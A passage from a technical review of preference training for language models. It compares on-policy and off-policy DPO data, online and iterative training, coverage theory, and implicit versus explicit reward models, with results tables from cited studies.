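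The results from the trained models are also inconclusive. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.4 with the full method and 86.4 with ordinary DPO on the human-corrected pairs. But the full method includes an additional loss, and without it the score was 86.2. On another test, HallusionBench, the method scored higher than ordinary DPO even without that loss (53.4% against 51.3%). The two sets of pairs also differ in content, because the model wrote its pairs from altered images. For example, it wrote some chosen responses from an enlarged view of the important detail and the matching rejected responses from an image with that detail partly erased.

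### When other models' responses worked better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources directly in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their off-policy data were the UltraFeedback pairs. For the on-policy data, the model being trained wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both sets.

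Three models were trained for one or two rounds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had only been through SFT. When the second round was on-policy, the model wrote new responses after the first round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
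|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Off-policy | None | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| On-policy | None | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback. Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback in the first round, but its own responses became much more useful after that. Training Zephyr first on off-policy data and then on its own responses gave 33.28%, 11 points more than the reverse order.

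Phi-2 did slightly better with off-policy data in every comparison, but it hardly improved. With 805 questions, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to 0.8 points, so most of the differences in its column could be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of training. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and needs diverse responses to learn them. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it has learned the preferences in general terms and benefits more from high-quality responses. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr reached it after one round of training on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never reached it.

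To separate these properties from authorship, they trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. GPT-4 preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones in 59% of comparisons, corrected for length. But the two responses in each pair were more alike than those in UltraFeedback pairs, measured by the difference between their log-probabilities.

| Source of pairs | Zephyr after one round | Zephyr when an UltraFeedback round came first |
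|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.77% | 23.77% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.53% | 29.32% |
| Zephyr itself | 13.70% | 33.28% |

In the first round, the Llama pairs did no better than Zephyr's own, even though a much stronger model wrote them. In the second round, both sets beat UltraFeedback. So something other than whether Zephyr wrote the responses explains why UltraFeedback did worse than the two sets that each came from a single model.

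In the second round, Zephyr's own responses beat Llama's by 4 points after correcting for length, but without the correction the two models were level, with win rates of 36.9% and 37.0%. Any advantage of on-policy data here is in scoring as well with shorter answers.

### Other explanations for the two stages

The experiments don't clearly show that UltraFeedback helped because it was diverse. A large difference in log-probability within a pair is weak evidence that the whole dataset is varied. It may only mean that two different models wrote the responses, in which case their quality probably differs more too. The single-generator sets had only two samples per prompt, which tends to leave a small quality gap. Xiao and colleagues got much better results from five samples than from two. With more samples, Zephyr's own responses might have done much better in the first round.

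UltraFeedback may have added so little in the second round because the model had already trained on it. It is a fixed dataset, so the second round seems to have reused the same pairs, whereas the Llama pairs and Zephyr's new responses had not been used before. The other runs support this explanation. In the second round, UltraFeedback added 8.5 points for Zephyr when the first round had used on-policy data, but only 3.0 when the first round had also used UltraFeedback. For Llama-3, the gains were 2.3 and 0.1 points respectively.

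Zephyr may also have needed to learn to write fuller answers. One round of training on UltraFeedback raised its average answer length on the benchmark from 824 characters to 1,903, while one round on its own responses instead raised it to 1,278. A model that always answers briefly can't generate long answers to learn from. In one test prompt, a user asked for a word to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress", and the SFT model answered "Red". After an off-policy round and then an on-policy round, the model listed ten kinds of dress with descriptions and offered further help, though most people would probably prefer the first answer.

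### A test for choosing between the two sources

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to decide, before training, which data to use. The current model writes two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the labeller compares each with two off-policy responses to the same prompt. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons, the model should train on them, and otherwise on the off-policy data. Generating and comparing the responses takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

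The justification starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$ that reproduces the labeller's preferences:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

The labeller then prefers whichever response is more likely under $\pi_G$. Sun and colleagues ask whether the policy or the source of the off-policy data agrees with this ranking more often. They assume that each gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's. On a pair with one response from each, the policy then agrees with $\pi_G$ exactly when the labeller prefers the policy's response, so the policy's win rate answers the question. The assumption held for the policies in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Nobody can check it for UltraFeedback, because no probabilities are available for its mixture of models.

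The test picked the better source in eight of nine cases, which covered each model at the start and after each kind of first round. Llama-3's own responses won between 62% and 69% of comparisons, and Phi-2's won about a quarter. The win rate of Zephyr's own responses rose from 40% to 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback, which matches the change in which source gave it better results.

The exception was Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. Its own responses won 58% of comparisons, but it gained only 5.5 points from training on them, compared with 8.5 from training on UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of its responses, since a different judge, GPT-4, preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses only 46% of the time. This comparison was harder than the original test, which also included UltraFeedback's rejected responses.

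The test only measures whose responses the labeller prefers. It doesn't measure diversity, which is supposed to matter most in the first stage. A simpler rule, training on whichever source writes better responses, would explain most of the results. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. But it can't explain why the Llama pairs did so much worse than UltraFeedback in Zephyr's first round, unless a small quality gap caused the difference.

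The models in these experiments had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The test was also right for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia's win rate never reached 3%. PairRM was the only labeller and AlpacaEval 2 the only benchmark, so using a different labeller or benchmark could move the boundary. With another loss, SLiC-HF, the test favoured on-policy data for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, but training on that data cut the win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

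### Weak models and rare good responses

Zephyr's results seem to contradict those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found on-policy sampling most useful when the reference model rarely writes good responses. Zephyr should fit that description better than Llama-3, but at first it did better with other models' responses.

The two studies used different alternatives to on-policy data. Tajwar and colleagues used older samples from the same model, which were no better than the new ones, while Zephyr used a dataset that included responses from GPT-4. Repeated sampling also lets a model improve step by step, whereas a single batch depends on what the model can already do. If a model writes a good response 2% of the time, two samples will include at least one for only 4% of prompts, and eight samples for 15%.

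A stronger generator doesn't always help, though. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, Llama-2-7B did better when trained on its own pairs than on pairs from the stronger Gemma-2-9B, but the smaller Llama-3.2-1B did not.

*CroCo* (2026), which describes a method for training models across languages, tests more directly whether it matters which model writes the pairs. Training on a model's own pairs came out ahead in 11 of 14 settings for aya-3B and in 10 of 14 for EuroLLM-9B. When EuroLLM-9B trained on aya-3B's pairs instead, it gained at most 1.7 points over its starting level, and many scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

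*CroCo* concludes that the difference comes from which model wrote the responses, not from their quality. The results for aya-3B do show that nothing was wrong with the pairs themselves. But aya-3B is a third of the size of EuroLLM-9B, and responses good enough to teach a small model may be too weak for a larger one. Training aya-3B on responses written by EuroLLM-9B would help to separate the two explanations.

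### Mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs

Dataset builders can use different response sources for different prompts. Pan and colleagues started with two sets of UltraFeedback pairs, one with good chosen responses and one with poor ones. They replaced 10% or 20% of each set with pairs that included an on-policy response, then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on each mixture.

| Mean score, chosen | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
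|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8% | 58.6% |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9% | 56.4% |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6% | 56.2% |

When the chosen responses were good, including 10% on-policy pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points and the mathematics score slightly, but lowered the TruthfulQA score. Doubling the share brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were poor, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 1.9 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data can amplify the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones.

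The gain with poor responses may be even smaller. The scores in the fourth row are identical on all five benchmarks to those of an earlier run whose chosen responses averaged −4.90, not −4.18. The run whose chosen responses averaged −4.18, with the same rejected responses as this mixture, reached 26.7%. Compared with that run, on-policy data added 1.0 point.

The cause of the larger gain is hard to identify because of how Pan and colleagues built the on-policy pairs. The model wrote eight responses to a prompt, and a reward model compared the best of them with the existing chosen response. According to the published algorithm, the higher-scoring of the two became the chosen response and the other became the rejected one. The chosen response could therefore improve but not get worse, while a fairly good response replaced the original rejected one. But elsewhere the paper says that all the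 mixtures at one quality level share the same chosen responses, which would mean that only the rejected ones changed.

In either case, the new pairs changed the quality of the responses as well as who wrote them. A smaller gain from the best of eight responses by a different model, matched for score, would be much stronger evidence that authorship matters.

*Tulu 3* (2024) used a similar mixture on a larger scale. It reused prompts from the SFT stage to make 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 on-policy pairs. In each on-policy pair, the SFT model wrote one response and a model from a pool wrote the other. GPT-4o rated the responses, so either could become the chosen response. The on-policy pairs made up about 7% of the final dataset of 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 6% of the dataset for the 70B model.

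Before settling on this, the developers compared three datasets for the 8B model: one with only off-policy pairs, one in which every pair had a response from the SFT model, and a combination of the two. They balanced the pairs in the combined dataset so that each generator contributed equally. Including on-policy data raised the average benchmark score compared with using only off-policy pairs.

Another experiment in *Tulu 3* makes it less likely that the combined dataset did better simply because it added pairs to the off-policy one. The developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more combinations of the same four responses per prompt. The average score hardly changed, and results on GSM8K and AlpacaEval got slightly worse. Adding more prompts did help, especially prompts the model had not seen during SFT.

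## What is lost without fresh samples during training

Responses that a model wrote before training show only what its starting version could do. DPO then changes the model, and an offline run never samples from the changed version. The usual argument that this does harm has three premises:

1. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset.
2. Training changes what the model writes.
3. The new responses have no labels.

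If all three hold, training doesn't correct mistakes that the model starts making partway through, or reinforce good answers that it has only just learned to write.

The second premise is a matter of degree. A high $\beta$, a low learning rate or a short run keeps the model close to its starting point, so the old samples remain fairly representative of what it writes. The third premise does not account for how far old labels carry over to new responses, since a label against one invented reference is also some evidence against the next. A dataset can also contain labelled responses much like those the model will later write, especially if a stronger model wrote some of them.

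The DPO loss has no term for responses outside the training pairs, but updating the model on one pair also changes the probabilities of those responses, because all responses depend on the same parameters.

### A theorem about unseen responses

One published theorem seems to rule this out. Let $y_h$ be a high-reward response that never occurs in the data. According to Theorem 4.1 of Pan and colleagues, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability exactly where it was:

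$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x)$$

DPO may be able to teach a model to write a good response that its dataset lacks. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three bold headings to two, and it went on to write 81.

The proof works with the log-ratio $f(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ and describes a training step with learning rate $\alpha$ as

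$$f_{t+1}(y) = f_t(y) - \alpha\, \frac{\delta \mathcal{L}}{\delta f(y)}$$

Training can change the log-ratio of a response that never enters the loss, even though the derivative of the loss with respect to that log-ratio is zero. There are two reasons why training cannot adjust one log-ratio without affecting others.

One reason DPO can make unseen responses more likely is that probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a model has no shared parameters, only a table with one raw score per response, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The chosen response starts at 10%, the rejected one at 40% and all the unseen responses together at 50%. If a DPO step raises the chosen score by 0.5 and lowers the rejected score by 0.5, the new probabilities are 18%, 27% and 55%. The unseen responses gain 5 points in total, and good and bad ones gain in the same proportion.

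The other reason is that a neural network does share parameters. Let $g_h$, $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the unseen, chosen and rejected responses, and $w$ the pair's gradient weight. To first order, one step changes the unseen response by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x) = \alpha \beta w \; g_h \cdot (g_c - g_r)$$

This is zero only if $g_h$ is exactly perpendicular to $g_c - g_r$, which almost never happens in a real network. So the theorem fails for neural networks, and even for the table. The data still contain no direct evidence about $y_h$, so its probability may move in the wrong direction.

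### Which unseen responses gain

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave an early example of DPO generalising in the wrong direction. A reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each and never writes a third. In the only preference pair, the first response is preferred to the second. If the policy's probabilities for them are $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the first. A policy trained with PPO would never write the third response, because PPO penalises divergence from the reference model on the policy's own samples.

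The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models don't assign, and on a preference without exceptions. But Xu and colleagues also trained a small neural network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that training can also shift the probability of unseen responses in the right direction. They describe three responses by the features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. Suppose the true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The published example has these weights the other way round, which would make the third response the worst.) The dataset compares only the first two responses. A model that scores responses by the same features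 learns from those comparisons that the second feature is worth 9 more than the first, so it also ranks the unseen third response highest. If all three responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy writes the third 98.9% of the time. Both responses in the data become less likely, which is correct here because the third has the highest reward.

Two simulations support this. In one, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the preference pairs covered only half of them. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was in the other half, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In the other, 500 responses had no features in common. The unseen half gained probability on average, although nothing in the data indicated which of its responses were good.

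A language model resembles the first simulation more than the second, but the features it learns may not be about quality. If longer answers usually won in the data, the model would also generalise to favour unseen answers that are even longer. Only sampling from the model after it has changed would reveal this.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the distribution behind a dataset represents what another policy would write. Song and colleagues use it to compare DPO with online reinforcement learning, assuming that the reference model wrote the data. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

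$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every response $y$ and every policy $\pi$. One possible policy always writes $y$, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$.

Suppose the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ against the true reward on the reference model's samples. With global coverage, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, measured by reward minus the KL penalty. Without global coverage, the shortfall has no upper bound. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the implicit reward is only 0.01 too low for every response the reference model can write, the policy's probabilities for those responses add up to $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%. The other 9.5% goes to responses the reference model never writes, which makes the KL penalty infinite.

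Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, so policies further away don't need to be covered. The constant for nearby policies is never larger than $C$ and may be much smaller.

This difference is less clear for language models than in the theorems. No response has a reference probability of zero, so the infinite penalty can't occur. But $C$ would have to be at least $10^{87}$ to cover one ordinary 400-token response with a log-probability of −200. The local constant can be just as large. A policy with a divergence of only 10 could put 5% of its probability on a response whose reference log-probability is −204, again a ratio of about $10^{87}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge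 that a bounded divergence allows exponentially large ratios, and they assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

Their analysis also led to a method, HyPO, that uses fresh samples without labelling them. It trains on a fixed set of pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty, estimated from responses that the current policy generates during training. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 30.7% with HyPO, 28.4% with DPO and 26.0% before training. Fresh samples can therefore help even without labels, because they make it possible to measure how far the policy has moved. HyPO still did worse than PPO on summarisation, so this measurement probably accounts for only part of the benefit of online training.

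### How resampling makes more prompts usable

Labelled fresh samples can do more, particularly on tasks where a program checks the answers. With eight samples and a success rate of $p$, the probability of getting both a correct and an incorrect response to pair is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | Chance of a usable pair |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
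| 98% | 15% |

If the starting model solves each of 1,000 problems 2% of the time, sampling eight responses per problem should give pairs for about 149 of them. If training on those pairs raises the success rate on the other 851 problems to 10%, a second round of eight responses each will give pairs for about 485 of these. Another eight responses each from the starting model would have given pairs for only about 127.

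Resampling works only if training on one problem helps the model solve another. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, which also weakens the case against fixed datasets.

Someone building a fixed dataset could instead draw more samples at the start. For a problem the starting model solves 2% of the time, 42 samples are as likely to give a preference pair as eight samples from an improved model that solves it 10% of the time. If the starting model's success rate is 0.1%, matching that chance takes 843 samples, so resampling an improved model takes far fewer samples for the hardest problems.

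The same formula applies to mistakes that training makes more common. If a mistake appears in 0.1% of the starting model's answers, a pool of eight will hardly ever contain it. Once the mistake appears in 20% of answers, 83% of fresh pools will contain answers both with and without it, which a labeller can pair. Resampling also drops problems that the model has learned to solve every time, whereas training on a fixed dataset keeps using them.

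### Iterative DPO, step by step

Each round of iterative DPO has five steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A labeller scores or checks them.
3. A selection rule turns each pool into one or more pairs and skips pools that give none.
4. DPO trains the current model on the new pairs.
5. The trained model becomes the generator for the next round.

Whoever runs this also has to decide whether to replace the reference model after each round. If the original reference model stays and the labeller's reward $r$ doesn't change, every round has the same ideal policy, and later rounds only help the model to get closer to it. If each round's result becomes the next reference model, the ideal policy after $K$ rounds is

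$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Three such rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same target as one round at $\beta = 0.033$. Part of the gain from extra rounds could therefore come from a weaker penalty on moving away from the starting model, and a single round with a lower $\beta$ would be a useful comparison.

### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

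Lanchantin and colleagues tested several values of $s$, the number of training steps between refreshes of the generator. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, each pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one.

The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests. It also gives AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard scores for the separate models trained on open-ended requests. The paper's headings for these scores seem to be out of order, so the columns here follow figures repeated elsewhere in the paper.

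| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – | – |
| Semi-online, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
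| Semi-online, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved every score, but its gains were only a quarter to just over half as large as online DPO's. Occasionally refreshing the generator closed most of the gap. In mathematics, a generator up to 100 steps old worked as well as the latest one. This makes training more efficient, because the generator can answer all the prompts for the interval between refreshes in parallel. On open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable, although intervals of 10 and 5 worked well.

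The offline run seems to have kept drawing new samples from the frozen starting model, judging by how the paper describes its measurements of the generator's output. If so, the run did worse because its generator was never updated, not because it lacked new text.

Training could still be unstable with fresh samples. In mathematics, online runs that kept the original reference model were more likely to collapse into very short answers, with lower rewards on held-out problems. On open-ended requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Adding an NLL term didn't help in mathematics, apparently because the chosen responses hardly lost probability without it.

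Fresh samples correct only the faults the labeller checks for, and only on the kinds of prompts in the training set. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on open-ended requests and maths problems together gave 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge.

### Whether the order of the data matters

Online and offline training runs differ in both the responses used and their order. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated these two differences. They used small models with 770 million parameters and the squared loss of Azar and colleagues instead of the DPO loss. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges.

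The offline runs trained on a fixed set of pairs labelled by the large model that stood in for humans. The online runs sampled their own responses, which a smaller preference model labelled. That smaller model was trained on the same fixed pairs, so the online runs had no extra judgments from the large model. They still reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

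Tang and colleagues then saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When the pairs were in random order, the model did little better than one trained on the original offline dataset on three of the four tasks, but came close to the online result on the fourth, a set of chat comparisons.

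A dataset with the right responses is not always enough, because the order of the pairs can also matter. In random order, the first pair may come from the end of the run and compare two answers that the model can't yet write, while a pair about an early mistake may come long after the model has stopped making it. A little shuffling did no harm, but more lowered performance sharply. This fits the later finding that a slightly outdated generator works as well as the latest one.

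Offline training on better responses didn't close the gap either. When the finished online model wrote both responses in every pair, training on them improved the starting model only slightly. Data resembling the starting model's own responses worked better. The offline models correctly ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the original dataset, compared with less than 50% for the online models, yet the online models wrote better responses. Measuring how well a model ranks old responses is evidently a poor substitute for testing the responses it now writes.

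These experiments used small models and are more than two years old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models. Lanchantin and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, but they report no run on shuffled online data.

### A research agent trained offline

Fresh samples are expensive when each one involves many web searches. *OffSeeker*, from January 2026, argues that research agents can do without them. It trains Qwen3-8B with SFT on 33,000 recorded research sessions, then with DPO on about 21,000 pairs built from the SFT model's own attempts. The table compares the results with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

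| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Offline DPO improved all six of OffSeeker's scores, by 2.2 points on average, and OffSeeker and the online-trained WebExplorer each won on three benchmarks. This is good evidence that an offline agent can compete with an online one. It doesn't show that online training would have added nothing to OffSeeker, because the two agents learned from different data and OffSeeker was already close to WebExplorer after SFT.

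Comparing the same agent before and after online training is more informative, but the results differ between agents. Online training raised the average score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent larger than OffSeeker, by 10.4 points over four benchmarks. Offline DPO raised OffSeeker's average on the same four by 2.7 points. DeepDive-9B, which is closer to OffSeeker in size, gained 3.0 points from online training on XBench-DeepSearch but hardly changed on the two BrowseComp tests.

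The main argument for offline training is its lower cost. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. *OffSeeker* estimates the fees for WebExplorer's online training at over $2,900 and lists its own as zero, but that zero excludes the searches needed to create the dataset. At the same assumed rate of 15 searches per task and $1 per thousand searches, recording the 33,000 sessions for SFT would have cost about $500, before counting discarded sessions or the attempts behind the DPO pairs. Reuse saves more, because other developers can train on the published sessions and pairs without paying for the searches again, while every online run needs new searches.

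## What is lost without a separate reward model

New samples must be labelled before DPO can train on them, and a reward model or a judge model often supplies the labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists the lack of a reward model among DPO's main differences from RLHF, but this difference is guaranteed only in the training step.

### Who labels what

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) describes six common preference datasets with about 947,000 comparisons in total. People labelled four of the datasets. GPT-4 labelled the two largest, UltraFeedback and Nectar, which contain about three quarters of the comparisons.

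| Labeller | How it labels a pair | Can it label new responses? |
|---|---|---|
| People, before training | They compare two existing responses | Only if someone pays them again |
| Reward model or judge model | It scores the candidate pool | Yes, but it may be less accurate on unfamiliar ones |
| Answer checker | It compares final answers with a known solution | Yes, for any problem with a stored solution |
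| The model in training | It scores its own responses, or writes a good and a bad one on request | Yes, as well as its own judgement allows |

A dataset builder with a reward model or an answer checker can run it again on new responses, so leaving it out of the DPO loss does little harm. A builder with human labels can train a reward model on them and use it to label new responses. The model being trained has to judge its own new responses only when there is no outside labeller at any stage.

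### The implicit reward as a judge

A model trained with DPO can score new responses without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. In a pair of responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher implicit reward becomes the chosen response. These scores would rank every pair as the true reward does if DPO had found the ideal policy, but in practice training fits them only to the pairs in the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well a DPO policy generalises compared with learning from an explicit reward function.

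Lin and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They trained an explicit model on each of three preference datasets and ran DPO on the same data, so the explicit model had no extra information. They then measured how often each kind of reward agreed with the labels on unseen pairs. The table averages the results over the three training datasets.

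| Model | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On unseen pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit one were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

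This difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on a Gemma-2B model already trained with DPO, pairing the best and worst of eight samples. With the explicit reward model as the labeller, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.6% in the first round and 13.9% in the second. With the implicit reward, it rose to 11.0% and then 11.1%. A win rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1 point, so the gain from the implicit reward could be due to chance.

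### Why paraphrases confuse the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. An explicit reward model first turns the prompt and response into a hidden representation $h$, a list of numbers that tends to reflect meaning. It then multiplies $h$ by a learned vector to get the reward. If training changes only that vector, one step on a pair changes the reward of a new response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

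$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, w\; h(x',y') \cdot \big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ the pair's gradient weight. A new response gains reward if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a model can give four one-word replies, and a DPO step that prefers "Yes" to "No" raises the raw score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "No" by 0.5.

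| Reply | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 45% | 59% |
| Sure | 40% | 32% |
| No (rejected) | 10% | 5% |
| Never | 5% | 4% |

The responses "Sure" and "Never" each lose a fifth of their probability, so their implicit rewards stay equal and can't be used to tell which response is better. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit rewards stay equal for all one-token responses missing from the training data, as long as the hidden representations don't change. An explicit reward model can still rank such responses correctly if their representations reflect their meaning.

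With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie, because raising the probability of the chosen wording can lower the probability of its paraphrases. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward model and an implicit reward on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four handwritten expressions of agreement, and the rejected ones were four of disagreement. Both rewards ranked these responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit reward model stayed at 100% accuracy while the implicit reward fell to 2%. This is an extreme test because every prompt used the same eight responses.

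They also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Unseen pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
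| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results for changed wording support the explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for the implicit reward's 10-point lead when models trained on UltraFeedback were tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave that open. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on a similar test. After training on UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored 71.7% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, and the explicit reward model scored 83.0%. The two studies report similar scores for the implicit reward, so the conflict comes from the explicit models. It is still unclear which kind of reward generalises better to a new subject.

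### Loops in which the model labels its own responses

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used written judgements instead of the implicit reward. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging in which the scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and judged each response three times, giving it a score out of 5 each time. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, unless those averages were equal.

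Two rounds of DPO, on 3,964 and then 6,942 such pairs, raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became a better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the new pairs contained few examples of judging. However, its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and these win rates are not corrected for length. Mathematics and reasoning improved little. Yuan and colleagues ran no further rounds and expected the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps.

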